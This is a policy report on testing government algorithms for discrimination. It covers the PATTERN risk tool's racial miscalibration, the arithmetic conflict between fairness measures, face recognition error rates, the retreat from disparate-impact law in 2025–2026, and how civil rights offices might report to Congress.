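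The result affects how soon someone can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. Those at minimum or low risk on both scores earn another five days if their risk doesn't rise over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of programs, the higher rate gives a prisoner 180 days of credit instead of 120. The government soon also used the tool to help determine who could leave prison early during the COVID-19 pandemic (Cyphert, 2020, *Reprogramming Recidivism*).

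PATTERN is reasonably good at ranking people by risk. The fourth official review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019. Given two randomly chosen men, one who reoffended within three years and one who didn't, the reoffender would have the higher general score about 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

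A tool can rank people well and still exaggerate one group's risk. It is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. If 40 percent of white men with a certain score reoffend, about 40 percent of Black men with that score should too. PATTERN's general scores fail this test because Black, Hispanic and Asian people of both sexes reoffended less often than white people of the same sex with the same score. PATTERN therefore overstated their risk relative to white people's.

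Part of the problem may be that PATTERN predicts arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure based on convictions. The National Institute of Justice wrote that the new measure might reduce some of the racial differences, but it couldn't predict when the data would be ready.

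The Justice Department has revised PATTERN several times since releasing it in 2019. In January 2020 it removed two items that critics believed worsened racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice. A year later, its consultants found errors in how the developers had coded and scored some of the remaining items. The department corrected these in version 1.3, which neither worsened nor solved the racial problem. In April 2022 it also changed the score ranges for the risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Version 1.3 was still the most recent in January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026).

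### Why calibration and equal false positive rates conflict

Another common test of fairness is the false positive rate, which is how often a tool flags people who would not do the predicted thing. For PATTERN, a flag means a rating of medium or high risk. The table shows the reviewers' three-year results for each sex. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffended, and the share caught is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged.

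| Score | Reoffended | Precision | Share caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | 46.8% | 68% | 70% | 29% |
| General, women | 31.4% | 61% | 36% | 11% |
| Violence, men | 18.9% | 32% | 78% | 38% |
| Violence, women | 5.5% | 18% | 24% | 7% |

Men who didn't reoffend were more than twice as likely as such women to get a medium or high general score. At first sight PATTERN looks unfair to men, but some of this difference is arithmetic. The four quantities in the table are linked by a formula, in which p is the share of a group that actually reoffends:

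False positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−precision)/precision] × share of true cases caught

An invented example shows why. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 50 percent of Group A and 30 percent of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 70 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 70 percent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
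| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders caught (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and, at the same precision, makes more mistakes. Group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so those mistakes affect a larger share of them.

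An agency could raise Group B's false positive rate to 30 percent by wrongly flagging 210 of its members instead of 90, but precision in Group B would fall to 50 percent. Or it could lower Group A's rate to 13 percent and keep the same precision, but only by catching 30 percent of Group A's reoffenders instead of 70 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool that catches anyone can have the same precision, false positive rate and share of reoffenders caught in both groups.

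Calibration is similar to precision but concerns every score, not just those above a cutoff, and it leads to the same conflict. If a tool is calibrated, a group with a higher actual rate of reoffending will tend to have more people above the cutoff, including more who never reoffend. An agency can therefore truthfully say that its scores mean the same thing for everyone, even if critics are right that the tool more often wrongly flags people in one group. Neither fact determines whether the disparity is unlawful.

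The formula also helps explain the actual difference between men's and women's false positive rates. Men reoffend more often, which raises their rate. The women's general tool also flags far fewer people and misses 64 percent of reoffenders. If it caught 70 percent of them with the same precision, the false positive rate for women would be about 20 percent, still below the men's 29 percent. In practice, flagging more women would probably reduce precision and raise the rate further.

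An agency has to choose between fairness measures because they conflict mathematically. That conflict doesn't require a tool to overstate the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people who have the same score, so it doesn't excuse PATTERN's racial miscalibration.

### Error rates in face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photos to determine whether they show the same person. It can wrongly match photos of two people, or fail to match two photos of the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tests algorithms that developers submit and publishes tables of the results by demographic group on *FRTE Demographics*. It last updated the tables in March 2025.

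NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches about 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. It then compares the false match rates for people from five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. In its tables, NIST lists how many times higher the rate is in the worst group than in the best, and compares specific groups, such as East Africans with Eastern Europeans and women with men. A civil rights office could look up an algorithm in these tables before its agency bought it.

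Better cameras could prevent many missed matches, which depend much more on the photos than false matches do. Poor lighting can make dark-skinned people harder to recognize, and a camera at the wrong height can do the same for very tall or short people. Better cameras would not fix the differences between groups in false matches, which occur even when the photos are excellent. Those differences sometimes arise because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group.

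NIST found in 2019 that most algorithms had different error rates for different groups. One algorithm wrongly matched 0.1 percent of pairs of Black women and 0.025 percent of pairs of Black men. The rate for Black women was 10 times the rate for white men, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The association, a trade group, stresses that even the highest of these rates is only one in a thousand.

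Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when the software searches a large database, as the immigration app Mobile Fortify does. If a program compares one face in turn with 100,000 photos of people from the same group, an error rate of 0.01 percent would produce about 10 false matches, and a rate of 0.1 percent about 100. Actual search systems can use stricter thresholds, and NIST warns that some work differently and need separate tests.

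Algorithms have also improved a great deal since 2019. In a set of slides, Grother, who works on NIST's tests, charts one developer's gains from 2017 to 2026 and warns that agencies may keep using old versions. An office should therefore check the test results for the exact version its agency uses.

### Who found the problems

Published accounts of these cases credit researchers, auditors and government laboratories, but not civil rights offices.

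| Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Racial gap in tax audits | University researchers working with IRS and Treasury staff |
| Unusually high rates of EITC audits in five southern states | The Treasury's inspector general for taxes |
| Unanswered letters counted as successful audits | GAO |
| Scoring errors and racial overprediction in PATTERN | Outside consultants hired by the Justice Department |
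| Different error rates in face recognition | NIST |

The Homeland Security civil rights office investigated ICE's face recognition searches of Maryland drivers, but the reported result was new oversight, not a measurement of error rates.

The people who found these problems had access that the Eliminating BIAS Act doesn't guarantee. The audit researchers had nearly every individual tax return for 2014. The PATTERN consultants had prison records and arrest data, and a law required an annual review.

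### Signs of a bad test

An office should distrust a finding about a small group, even a reassuring one. The PATTERN review included only 96 Asian women, and police arrested one of them for violence within three years, a rate of 1 percent compared with 5.5 percent for all women. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6 percent. The result therefore can't show whether Asian women differ from other women, much less whether the tool works for them. Combining several years of records can help, as it did with the random tax audits.

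The choice of comparison group can also hide a problem. If the IRS had only compared EITC claimants with everyone else, it might have concluded that Black taxpayers faced more audits only because more of them claimed the credit. Comparing Black claimants with other claimants revealed the larger disparity. Combining men and women when testing PATTERN would also be misleading, because Black women reoffended less often than white women (26.6 percent versus 34.2 percent), while Black men had one of the highest rates among men.

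A test that uses data only on the people an agency chose to investigate is weaker still, because it can't show how many offenders the agency overlooked in each group. Random checks avoid this problem, but they cost money and bother honest people, so an office may have to argue for them.

A sound test of a model can still miss harm from the way staff use the model. The PATTERN reviewers calculated scores afterward from prison records and counted prisoners on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as not enrolled. The Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled, so some prisoners' official scores differ from the ones the reviewers tested. Staff also completed only about 75 percent of initial risk assessments on time in the period GAO examined, and the bureau didn't always apply the credits that prisoners had earned toward moving to a halfway house or home confinement.

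Laboratory tests of face recognition have the same weakness, because they can measure how often the software makes a false match but not how often police ignore evidence against the match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

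## Deciding what to do when a disparity is found

Suppose the civil rights office at the invented benefits agency tests the fraud software and confirms that it disproportionately sends investigators to Black claimants, who commit no more fraud than anyone else. The Eliminating BIAS Act creates no ban, penalty or right to sue, so any fix would depend on the agency head and on other laws. Disparate-impact law fits this problem best, but the administration has largely stopped enforcing it.

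### From finding to decision

The bill sets out no procedure for handling a disparity, so each office would need its own. An office could reasonably work in the order of the courts' three-step test for disparate impact, even in cases that never reach court.

The office should first document the gap in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, including the software version, the dates, the comparison groups and the margin of error. It must also decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. For hiring tools, the usual test comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", a gap is a warning sign if one group's pass rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. If software passes 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 75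 percent, which is below the threshold. This test may not last, because a proposal to withdraw the guidelines was under White House review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The program's managers should then justify how the software works. For a hiring test, the evidence is usually a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do better in the job. For the fraud software, managers would have to show that northern claims are riskier, but a random sample of claims would disprove this.

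Even if the managers have a good reason, the office should look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a design that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. Training the fraud software on randomly chosen claims would probably qualify. The retrained software should also catch more fraud, because the present version ranks ordinary northern claims above suspicious southern ones. Other improvements cost money, as in the IRS simulations, where the target that reversed the racial gap raised more tax but made the audits nearly ten times as expensive.

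The agency head then has to decide whether to change the software, withdraw it or leave it alone. Memo M-25-21 gives the office some support if the disparity is unlawful, but little if it is lawful. Withdrawing the software may not help claimants. Investigators choosing claims by instinct might focus on the same neighborhoods, and the office would have no scores to check.

Sometimes an agency can't fix a disparity because the law causes it. For example, the tax credit's rules work badly for unmarried couples, and better software can't change who qualifies. The bill lets the head of the civil rights office, rather than the agency head, decide which new laws or administrative actions to recommend.

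*Attorney General Bonta Co-Leads Letter Opposing Trump’s Attack* (2026), a page of press releases from the California Attorney General, describes a school discipline case in which the state followed much of this sequence. State investigators examined seven school years of data from the Natomas Unified School District and found that schools disproportionately referred Black students and students with disabilities for discipline, and were more likely to suspend or expel them. They concluded that the district's policies weren't necessary to meet a legitimate educational purpose, because the district had less discriminatory ways to deal with misconduct. In October 2026 the district agreed to revise its policies, train staff and review expulsion cases every year. The state took almost four years to reach this agreement. It could also back its findings with a lawsuit, which an office created by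 the bill could not do.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal Department of Education would no longer pursue the racial part of that case on the same grounds. On 23 July 2026, it announced that it was removing disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discrimination only if there was intent to discriminate.

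Agencies could make this change themselves because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Court assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid, but noted their "considerable tension" with its earlier rulings.

In an executive order of 23 April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." He told agencies to give enforcement a low priority and the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations, according to the Justice Department. The department deleted its own disparate-impact provisions that December. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation had done the same by June 2026, according to de Kervor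 and Levine, two lawyers who oppose the policy. The Department of Health and Human Services has since issued its own final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

Agencies that regulate private companies have also cut back on disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rule. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to consider race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The housing department proposed in January to rescind its disparate-impact framework, and de Kervor and Levine still described this as a proposal in June. The EEOC closed all its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025. It also removed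 its 2023 AI guidance from its website.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further on 9 June 2026. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its lawyers concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the job discrimination law was unconstitutional. They kept the three steps but made each one easier for employers:

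- Applicants must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- Applicants must identify an alternative that works equally well, taking account of its cost and other burdens.

The stockroom employer who hires only tall people would pass the second step easily. He might also win at the third by arguing that step stools cost money and slow the work down.

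This opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. A federal agency could therefore follow the opinion, keep a hiring tool that produces a large racial gap, and still lose a lawsuit. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

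Court rulings on disparate impact have been mixed. In August 2024, a federal judge barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements in Louisiana. He thought the regulations were illegal everywhere but limited his order to that state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana* (2024). A month later, Louisiana asked him to vacate the regulations themselves (EPA, 2025). In September 2026, Dickerson reported in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* that a judge had done so and had permanently barred enforcement against Louisiana entities. But in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict against a mortgage lender under the fair housing and credit laws. The Supreme Court declined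 to review that decision in 2026.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general defended the disparate-impact doctrine in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call it a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. The argument is strong for Title VII, because Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into that statute. It is much weaker for Title VI, whose text doesn't mention disparate impact, so the administration only had to change regulations.

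The guidance creates no new obligations, and state law generally can't dictate how a federal agency runs its own programs. State law matters more for the organizations that agencies fund or regulate. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will forbid employers from using criteria with discriminatory effects, whatever their intent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. New Jersey's rules apply disparate-impact analysis to automated hiring tools (Mondaq). By contrast, Texas's AI law requires proof of intent and specifies that a disparate impact is not enough (National Law Review). A federal civil rights office could ask vendors that sell hiring software in Illinois or New Jersey for the results of any tests they have run there.

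### Which groups and which harms

The bill lists more protected characteristics than the main federal civil rights statutes do. The table compares some of the less familiar entries with existing federal law.

| Characteristic in the bill | Closest existing federal protection |
|---|---|
| Income level | No general ban on discrimination |
| Source of income | Lenders may not reject applicants because their income comes from public assistance |
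| Immigration status | Some protection in hiring for citizens and certain authorized immigrants |
| Limited English proficiency | Agencies have treated some language barriers as national-origin discrimination |
| Biometric information | No general ban on discrimination |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | Title VII covers both in employment, but the Fair Housing Act does not list them |
| Genetic information | Employers and health insurers may not discriminate on this ground |

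These additions would only widen what the office studies and reports, without making any new conduct illegal, but they could still cause a dispute. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), state attorneys general have sued the housing department over guidance issued in 2025. They allege that the guidance threatens the certification of state agencies that enforce protections beyond the federal list, including those for gender identity and source of income.

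Income level and immigration status are the most awkward characteristics on the bill's list, because many federal programs use them to decide who is eligible. Food assistance is supposed to treat rich and poor people differently, and Congress limits many benefits by immigration status. The bill excludes "the ability to pay for a specific good or service being offered" from income level, so a landlord could presumably check whether an applicant can afford the rent. It has no similar exclusion for eligibility rules. A sensible office would accept the limits Congress set and check whether software applies them accurately. For example, it could look for eligible families whom the software rejects because their pay varies from week to week.

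The list covers "actual or perceived" traits. If face-matching software used in immigration enforcement wrongly identifies a citizen as a deportable immigrant, the citizen has been harmed because of a perceived immigration status.

The list doesn't name political opinion, but it ends with any other classification that federal law protects. Civil service law bars agencies from discriminating by political affiliation in personnel decisions, so the office could argue that it should examine whether a federal hiring tool scores Republican applicants lower.

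The phrase "other harms" extends the office's work beyond unequal rates of approval or investigation. Suppose the fraud software wrongly flags the same share of English speakers and Spanish speakers, but the agency sends its letters only in English. The errors would then do more damage to Spanish speakers, because they are more likely to miss the deadline and lose their benefits.

The phrase is also vague. The bill limits the reports to harms connected to a protected characteristic, but the sentence that creates the offices could be read to cover harms of any kind, such as a data leak that affects everyone equally. An office with three technologists would do better to apply the narrower reading to both provisions.

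### Conflicting instructions about bias

The administration's rules on biased AI have a different goal. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favor. The White House's AI plan of the same month called for systems "free from top-down ideological bias." Its vague wording caused confusion until the budget office issued guidance in December, according to FedScoop. The guidance tells agencies to put the order's principles into their contracts, get documentation from vendors and give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

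Most of the systems in the earlier examples, including the invented fraud score, PATTERN and face-matching software, fall outside the order because they aren't language models. When an agency uses a language model, the order and the bill sometimes lead to the same fix. Suppose a chatbot that summarizes resumes describes identical resumes less favorably when the applicant's name is common among Black Americans. Removing the names before the resumes go to the chatbot would satisfy the civil rights office and fit the order, which is aimed at racial discrimination as well as ideology.

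The two can also conflict. Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to illustrate recruitment leaflets, and it draws almost every engineer as a white man. The civil rights office might ask for more varied pictures so the leaflets don't discourage other applicants. But the order lists the manipulation of how models represent race or sex as an example of the ideology it opposes. Procurement officials could reasonably conclude that an instruction to vary the engineers' race would violate the contract.

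More broadly, the bill would require staff to focus on discriminatory effects, while the April 2025 executive order tells agencies to give laws about such effects a low priority. A statute outranks an executive order, so the agency would still have to employ the staff and file the reports. But the bill doesn't require repairs, so the agency could comply with both by reporting a disparity and leaving the software unchanged.

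Federal funding rules could also become an obstacle. De Kervor and Levine report that in May 2026 the budget office proposed barring the use of federal funds to "promote or support theories of disparate-impact liability" unless a law expressly requires it. A cautious official might then refuse to let a university spend a grant on testing a state's benefits software for disparities, even though measuring a disparity doesn't promote a theory of liability.

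The office could also use an argument from the administration. In July 2025 the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria can be "unlawful proxies" if they track a protected characteristic or stand in for one. De Kervor and Levine point out that this reasoning itself relies on effects. If a state agency used the fraud software under a federal grant, the software's reliance on district would seem to be such a proxy.

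### The equal protection objection

Critics can argue that offices set up to find racial gaps would push agencies into racial discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) makes this argument about employers. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who may be liable for unequal results has a reason to track the results of each rule by race and change any rule that produces a disparity. OLC regards changing a rule to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination, even if the new rule never mentions race. The Constitution allows the government to discriminate by race only under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. OLC concludes that the government can't pressure employers into discrimination that it may not practice itself.

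Responding to a disparity can itself violate civil rights law, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and denied promotions to people who had earned them. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

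The Eliminating BIAS Act would put less pressure on agencies because it creates no liability. But an agency head who doesn't want to explain a disparity to Congress might still be tempted to remove it by requiring a higher fraud score for investigating Black claimants than for other claimants.

Supporters can reply that measuring a gap doesn't require an agency to treat anyone differently because of race. Analysts need data on race, or estimates of it, but the staff and software that decide individual cases don't. The table separates measurement from three ways of responding to a gap.

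| Action | Role of race | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap | Analysts compare group results | Generally accepted |
| Correct bad data or a bad target | None in individual decisions | Strong if the change improves accuracy |
| Choose the equally good design with the smallest gap | Group results influence the design | Disputed |
| Set different cutoffs by race | Race directly affects individual decisions | Almost certainly unlawful |

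Even the administration accepts some measurement of disparities. When the Justice Department deleted its disparate-impact provisions, it kept a rule that recipients should have racial and ethnic data available, and said that such data can help prove intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel also allows statistics as evidence of intent. Both object to making people liable for a disparity alone. The Justice Department also complains that the threat of liability forces organizations to study race, so it might not welcome a law that requires agencies to employ people to do so.

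Congress has already banned different cutoffs by race in employment tests. Outside employment, such cutoffs would have to survive strict scrutiny. These limits can make a disparity harder to correct. For example, the most direct way to stop PATTERN from overstating Black prisoners' risk would be to use a separate scale for each race. The tool already has separate scales for men and women, but courts judge sex classifications less strictly. The Justice Department would have to look for a race-neutral correction, such as predicting convictions instead of arrests, and it might not remove the whole error.

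Race-neutral changes made partly to narrow a racial gap are the hardest to judge. In 2022 the Justice Department adjusted PATTERN's risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact. If officials chose the new levels partly for that reason, the change would be suspect under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, even though the same levels applied to prisoners of every race. Yet the office's own version of the three-step test includes determining whether an equally effective alternative would have less disparate impact, which requires comparing results across groups.

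The Supreme Court hasn't settled the issue. In *Ricci*, it said an employer may consider how to make a test fair to people of all races before giving it. This suggests that an agency is safer changing software before launch than discarding results afterward. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld. The Office of Legal Counsel relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from that refusal. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case in which the Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court has not applied that limit to Title VII, and it did not decide in *Ricci* whether the statute's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional.

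The constitutional objection is much weaker for many other traits on the bill's list. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that disparate-impact claims about age don't raise the same problems, because courts review age classifications less strictly than racial ones. Classifications by income or disability don't trigger strict scrutiny either. An agency could therefore lower a cutoff for older applicants or redesign a form for disabled people with less constitutional risk, though it would still have to follow the program's statutes. For race, the agency should make the change that most improves accuracy and keep the evidence, so that it can defend the change without relying on the smaller racial gap.

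## Reporting to Congress and working across agencies

A civil rights office under the Eliminating BIAS Act would have to report to Congress, though it could not order its agency to fix a biased algorithm. The agency might still change the algorithm after a report, either to avoid embarrassment or because a congressional committee pressed it to. Every office would also join a working group set up by the Justice Department, where offices could share methods and findings.

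### The four subjects

In the text published by the U.S. Congress, each report must cover:

1. The state of the technology in the agency's field, including risks connected with protected characteristics.
2. "Any relevant steps" the agency has taken to reduce those harms.
3. What the agency has done to consult outsiders, from businesses and technical experts to workers' organizations and affected people.
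4. "Any relevant recommendations" for laws or administrative action.

This list suits a regulator fairly well. An office at a lending regulator could survey the software that lenders use to score applicants, explain how it might discriminate, and ask Congress for the power to obtain lenders' test results.

The list is weaker for agencies that run their own algorithms. The first item covers the field in general, so an office could discuss fraud detection software without naming the program its own agency uses. The second and fourth items include the word "any", so an agency that had done nothing would not have to report anything under them. The office submits the report itself, which gives it some independence, but the bill doesn't stop an agency head from editing the draft.

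### The calendar

The table assumes that the bill becomes law on 1 July 2027 and that everyone waits until the last permitted day.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Enactment (an invented date) |
| 1 July 2028 | First reports, and creation of the working group |
| 1 July 2030 | Second reports |
| 1 July 2032 | Third reports |

The working group and the first reports have the same deadline. A group created in June 2028 would be too late to give the offices a common format for those reports, so Congress might not receive comparable reports until 2030.

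An agency could adopt and retire an AI tool in the two years between reports. ICE, for example, began using a resume-screening tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July. But some government algorithms hardly change (GAO found IRS risk scores dating from 2001), and a careful test can take a year or more. Yearly reports would also take up more of a small office's time.

Congress could keep the two-year report and also require a short notice whenever an office finds a serious disparity or its agency launches a high-impact system. Offices could add their latest test results to the AI inventories that agencies already publish every year.

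### A useful report and an empty one

Here is how an office might report on the fraud software from the earlier examples. All the figures are invented.

| Subject | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Version 4 ranks claims by risk of fraud, and investigators check the top 20,000 each year. | The agency uses advanced analytics to protect taxpayers. |
| People affected | 200,000 claimants a year, half of them Black | The agency serves a diverse public. |
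| Test results by group | Version 4 selected 13.6 percent of Black claimants and 6.4 percent of others. Random checks found fraud in about 5 percent of claims in both groups. | The agency takes fairness seriously. |
| Changes made | Analysts retrained the software on randomly chosen claims. In a trial, version 5 selected 10.3 percent of Black claimants and 9.7 percent of others. | The agency continues to monitor its systems. |

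A committee that received the useful entry could ask when version 5 would replace version 4 and what the agency would do for people version 4 had wrongly selected. The empty entry gives the committee nothing to ask about, even though every sentence in it could be true and an agency could argue that it satisfies the bill.

The bill doesn't require the reports to list systems or include test results, and it sets no standard format. An office with hundreds of systems couldn't describe each one in detail, but it could list them all and give test results for the riskiest. Without a list, readers would not know which systems the office had left out.

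### Whether the public would see the reports

The bill doesn't mention publishing the reports, but a 2022 law, the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, partly fills that gap. Young and Halpern (2023), in *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance*, explain that agencies must send copies of their required reports to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. The requirement covers reports that go only to committees if the law mandating them dates from 23 December 2022 or later, as the Eliminating BIAS Act would. An agency must send its copy between 30 and 60 days after submitting the report to Congress, so the first reports in the example should reach the office by 30 August 2028.

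The exemptions could undo this. Agencies don't have to deposit reports that are sensitive for law enforcement, and that might exempt much of what ICE's office wrote. They also don't have to deposit any report that a law requires them to send to the Appropriations, Armed Services, Intelligence or foreign affairs committees. The bill requires agencies to send each report to "each congressional committee with jurisdiction" over the agency. The Appropriations committees handle the budgets of nearly every agency, so if they count as having jurisdiction, nearly every report would be exempt. Congress may not have intended this, and an agency could still publish voluntarily. Adding a sentence to the bill that requires publication, with a classified annex where necessary, would remove the doubt.

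Outsiders might not learn that an office had missed its reporting deadline. The Congressional Record lists reports that agencies send to the full House or Senate, but not those they send directly to committees, according to Young and Halpern.

### How often agencies file, and whether Congress reads

*Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compares the official online collection with the House Clerk's list of reports that agencies owe Congress. The list contains 3,297 requirements, and the collection held 1,057 reports. The analysis could match at least one report to only 266 of the requirements, or about 8 percent.

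Agencies will have delivered some of the other 92 percent to Congress without depositing copies, and the law exempts others from deposit. The collection only opened in October 2023, and the analysis used a language model to match reports with requirements, which caused some errors. The Clerk's list is also unreliable. About 37 percent of the deposited reports had no match on it, and it has no entries for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress therefore lacks a complete list of the reports agencies must send it, which makes a missing report easy to overlook.

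A 2018 law required 24 agencies to report every year on improvements to their websites. GAO found that only 70 percent submitted annual reports between December 2019 and December 2023, according to Nextgov's *Agencies have struggled to meet IDEA Act requirements, watchdog finds* (2024). Those reports went to the White House budget office, which has more day-to-day influence over agencies than most congressional committees. If agencies complied with the bill at the same rate, about 12 of the 41 that listed AI uses for 2025 would fail to report.

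There is less evidence on whether Congress uses the reports it gets. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that nobody followed up on late reports or monitored how Congress used the ones that arrived. That finding is old, but keeping track of reports remained a problem. In *Senate Report 117-106*, the committee backing the publication law wrote that Congress itself had trouble finding reports, and that committees often lost old ones when staff left. With two years between reports, the person who read an office's first report may well have left before the second arrives.

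Required reports can work when the law behind them is specific. The First Step Act called for a single risk assessment system, which became PATTERN, and for yearly reviews for unwarranted disparities between groups. The Justice Department later corrected scoring errors that its consultants found. The Eliminating BIAS Act calls for much vaguer information about many more systems.

Congress could also bar an agency from shifting extra money into AI until its civil rights office had reported. Some laws let an agency take certain actions, such as moving money from one purpose to another, only after it has filed a report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020). The restriction would work only if the bill also specified what the report must contain, because otherwise the agency could free up the money by filing an empty one.

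### The working group's forerunners

The bill gives the working group no tasks, so the head of the Civil Rights Division could comply by announcing the group and never calling a meeting. A more active group could agree on a report format, help small agencies with testing, and let offices share results when several agencies buy the same software.

The Biden administration tried something similar without a statute. In April 2023, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement saying that existing law applies to automated systems. According to the Justice Department, the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and Labor joined a year later.

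The statement contained no new rules. Its 2024 version mostly described what the Justice Department and the other signatories had already done. For instance, the CFPB had told lenders that using a complicated credit model didn't excuse them from giving rejected applicants specific reasons. The FTC had banned a company from using face recognition for surveillance after the company deployed it improperly.

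President Biden's AI order of October 2023 directed the head of the Civil Rights Division to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss algorithmic discrimination, closer coordination, public outreach and training (Federal Register, 2023). It also directed agencies to use their civil rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in federal benefit programs, and to consider consulting those offices before buying or designing such systems. Several agencies got specific assignments. For example, HUD had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements, and the Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring.

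The division held four meetings in 2024, in January, April, July and October. Officials from 14 agencies attended the April meeting. According to the Justice Department, agencies had completed all the order's 180-day civil rights tasks on schedule by July. At the October meeting, technologists discussed how to audit algorithms for bias, and the Justice Department introduced Laura Edelson, the division's new chief technologist. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that the agencies announced no specific enforcement actions or policies at that meeting.

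The meetings probably helped officials learn from one another, but the clearest products came from the order's assignments, each with a named agency and a deadline. The public summaries don't show whether the agencies would have done less without the meetings. The bill would set up similar meetings without such assignments.

### What survived

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, and agencies soon began removing related guidance, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The table also includes some earlier documents that the 2024 joint statement cited.

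| Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Labor Department guidance for contractors on AI in hiring (April 2024) | The department took it off its website by February 2025. |
| EEOC guidance on AI and job discrimination (2022 and 2023) | The EEOC took both documents off its website. |
| CFPB circulars on explaining credit decisions (2022 and 2023) | The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025. |
| HUD guidance on digital housing advertisements (April 2024) | HUD withdrew it. |
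| Health and Human Services rule on software that supports patient care (2024) | Repeal would require public notice and a comment period. |
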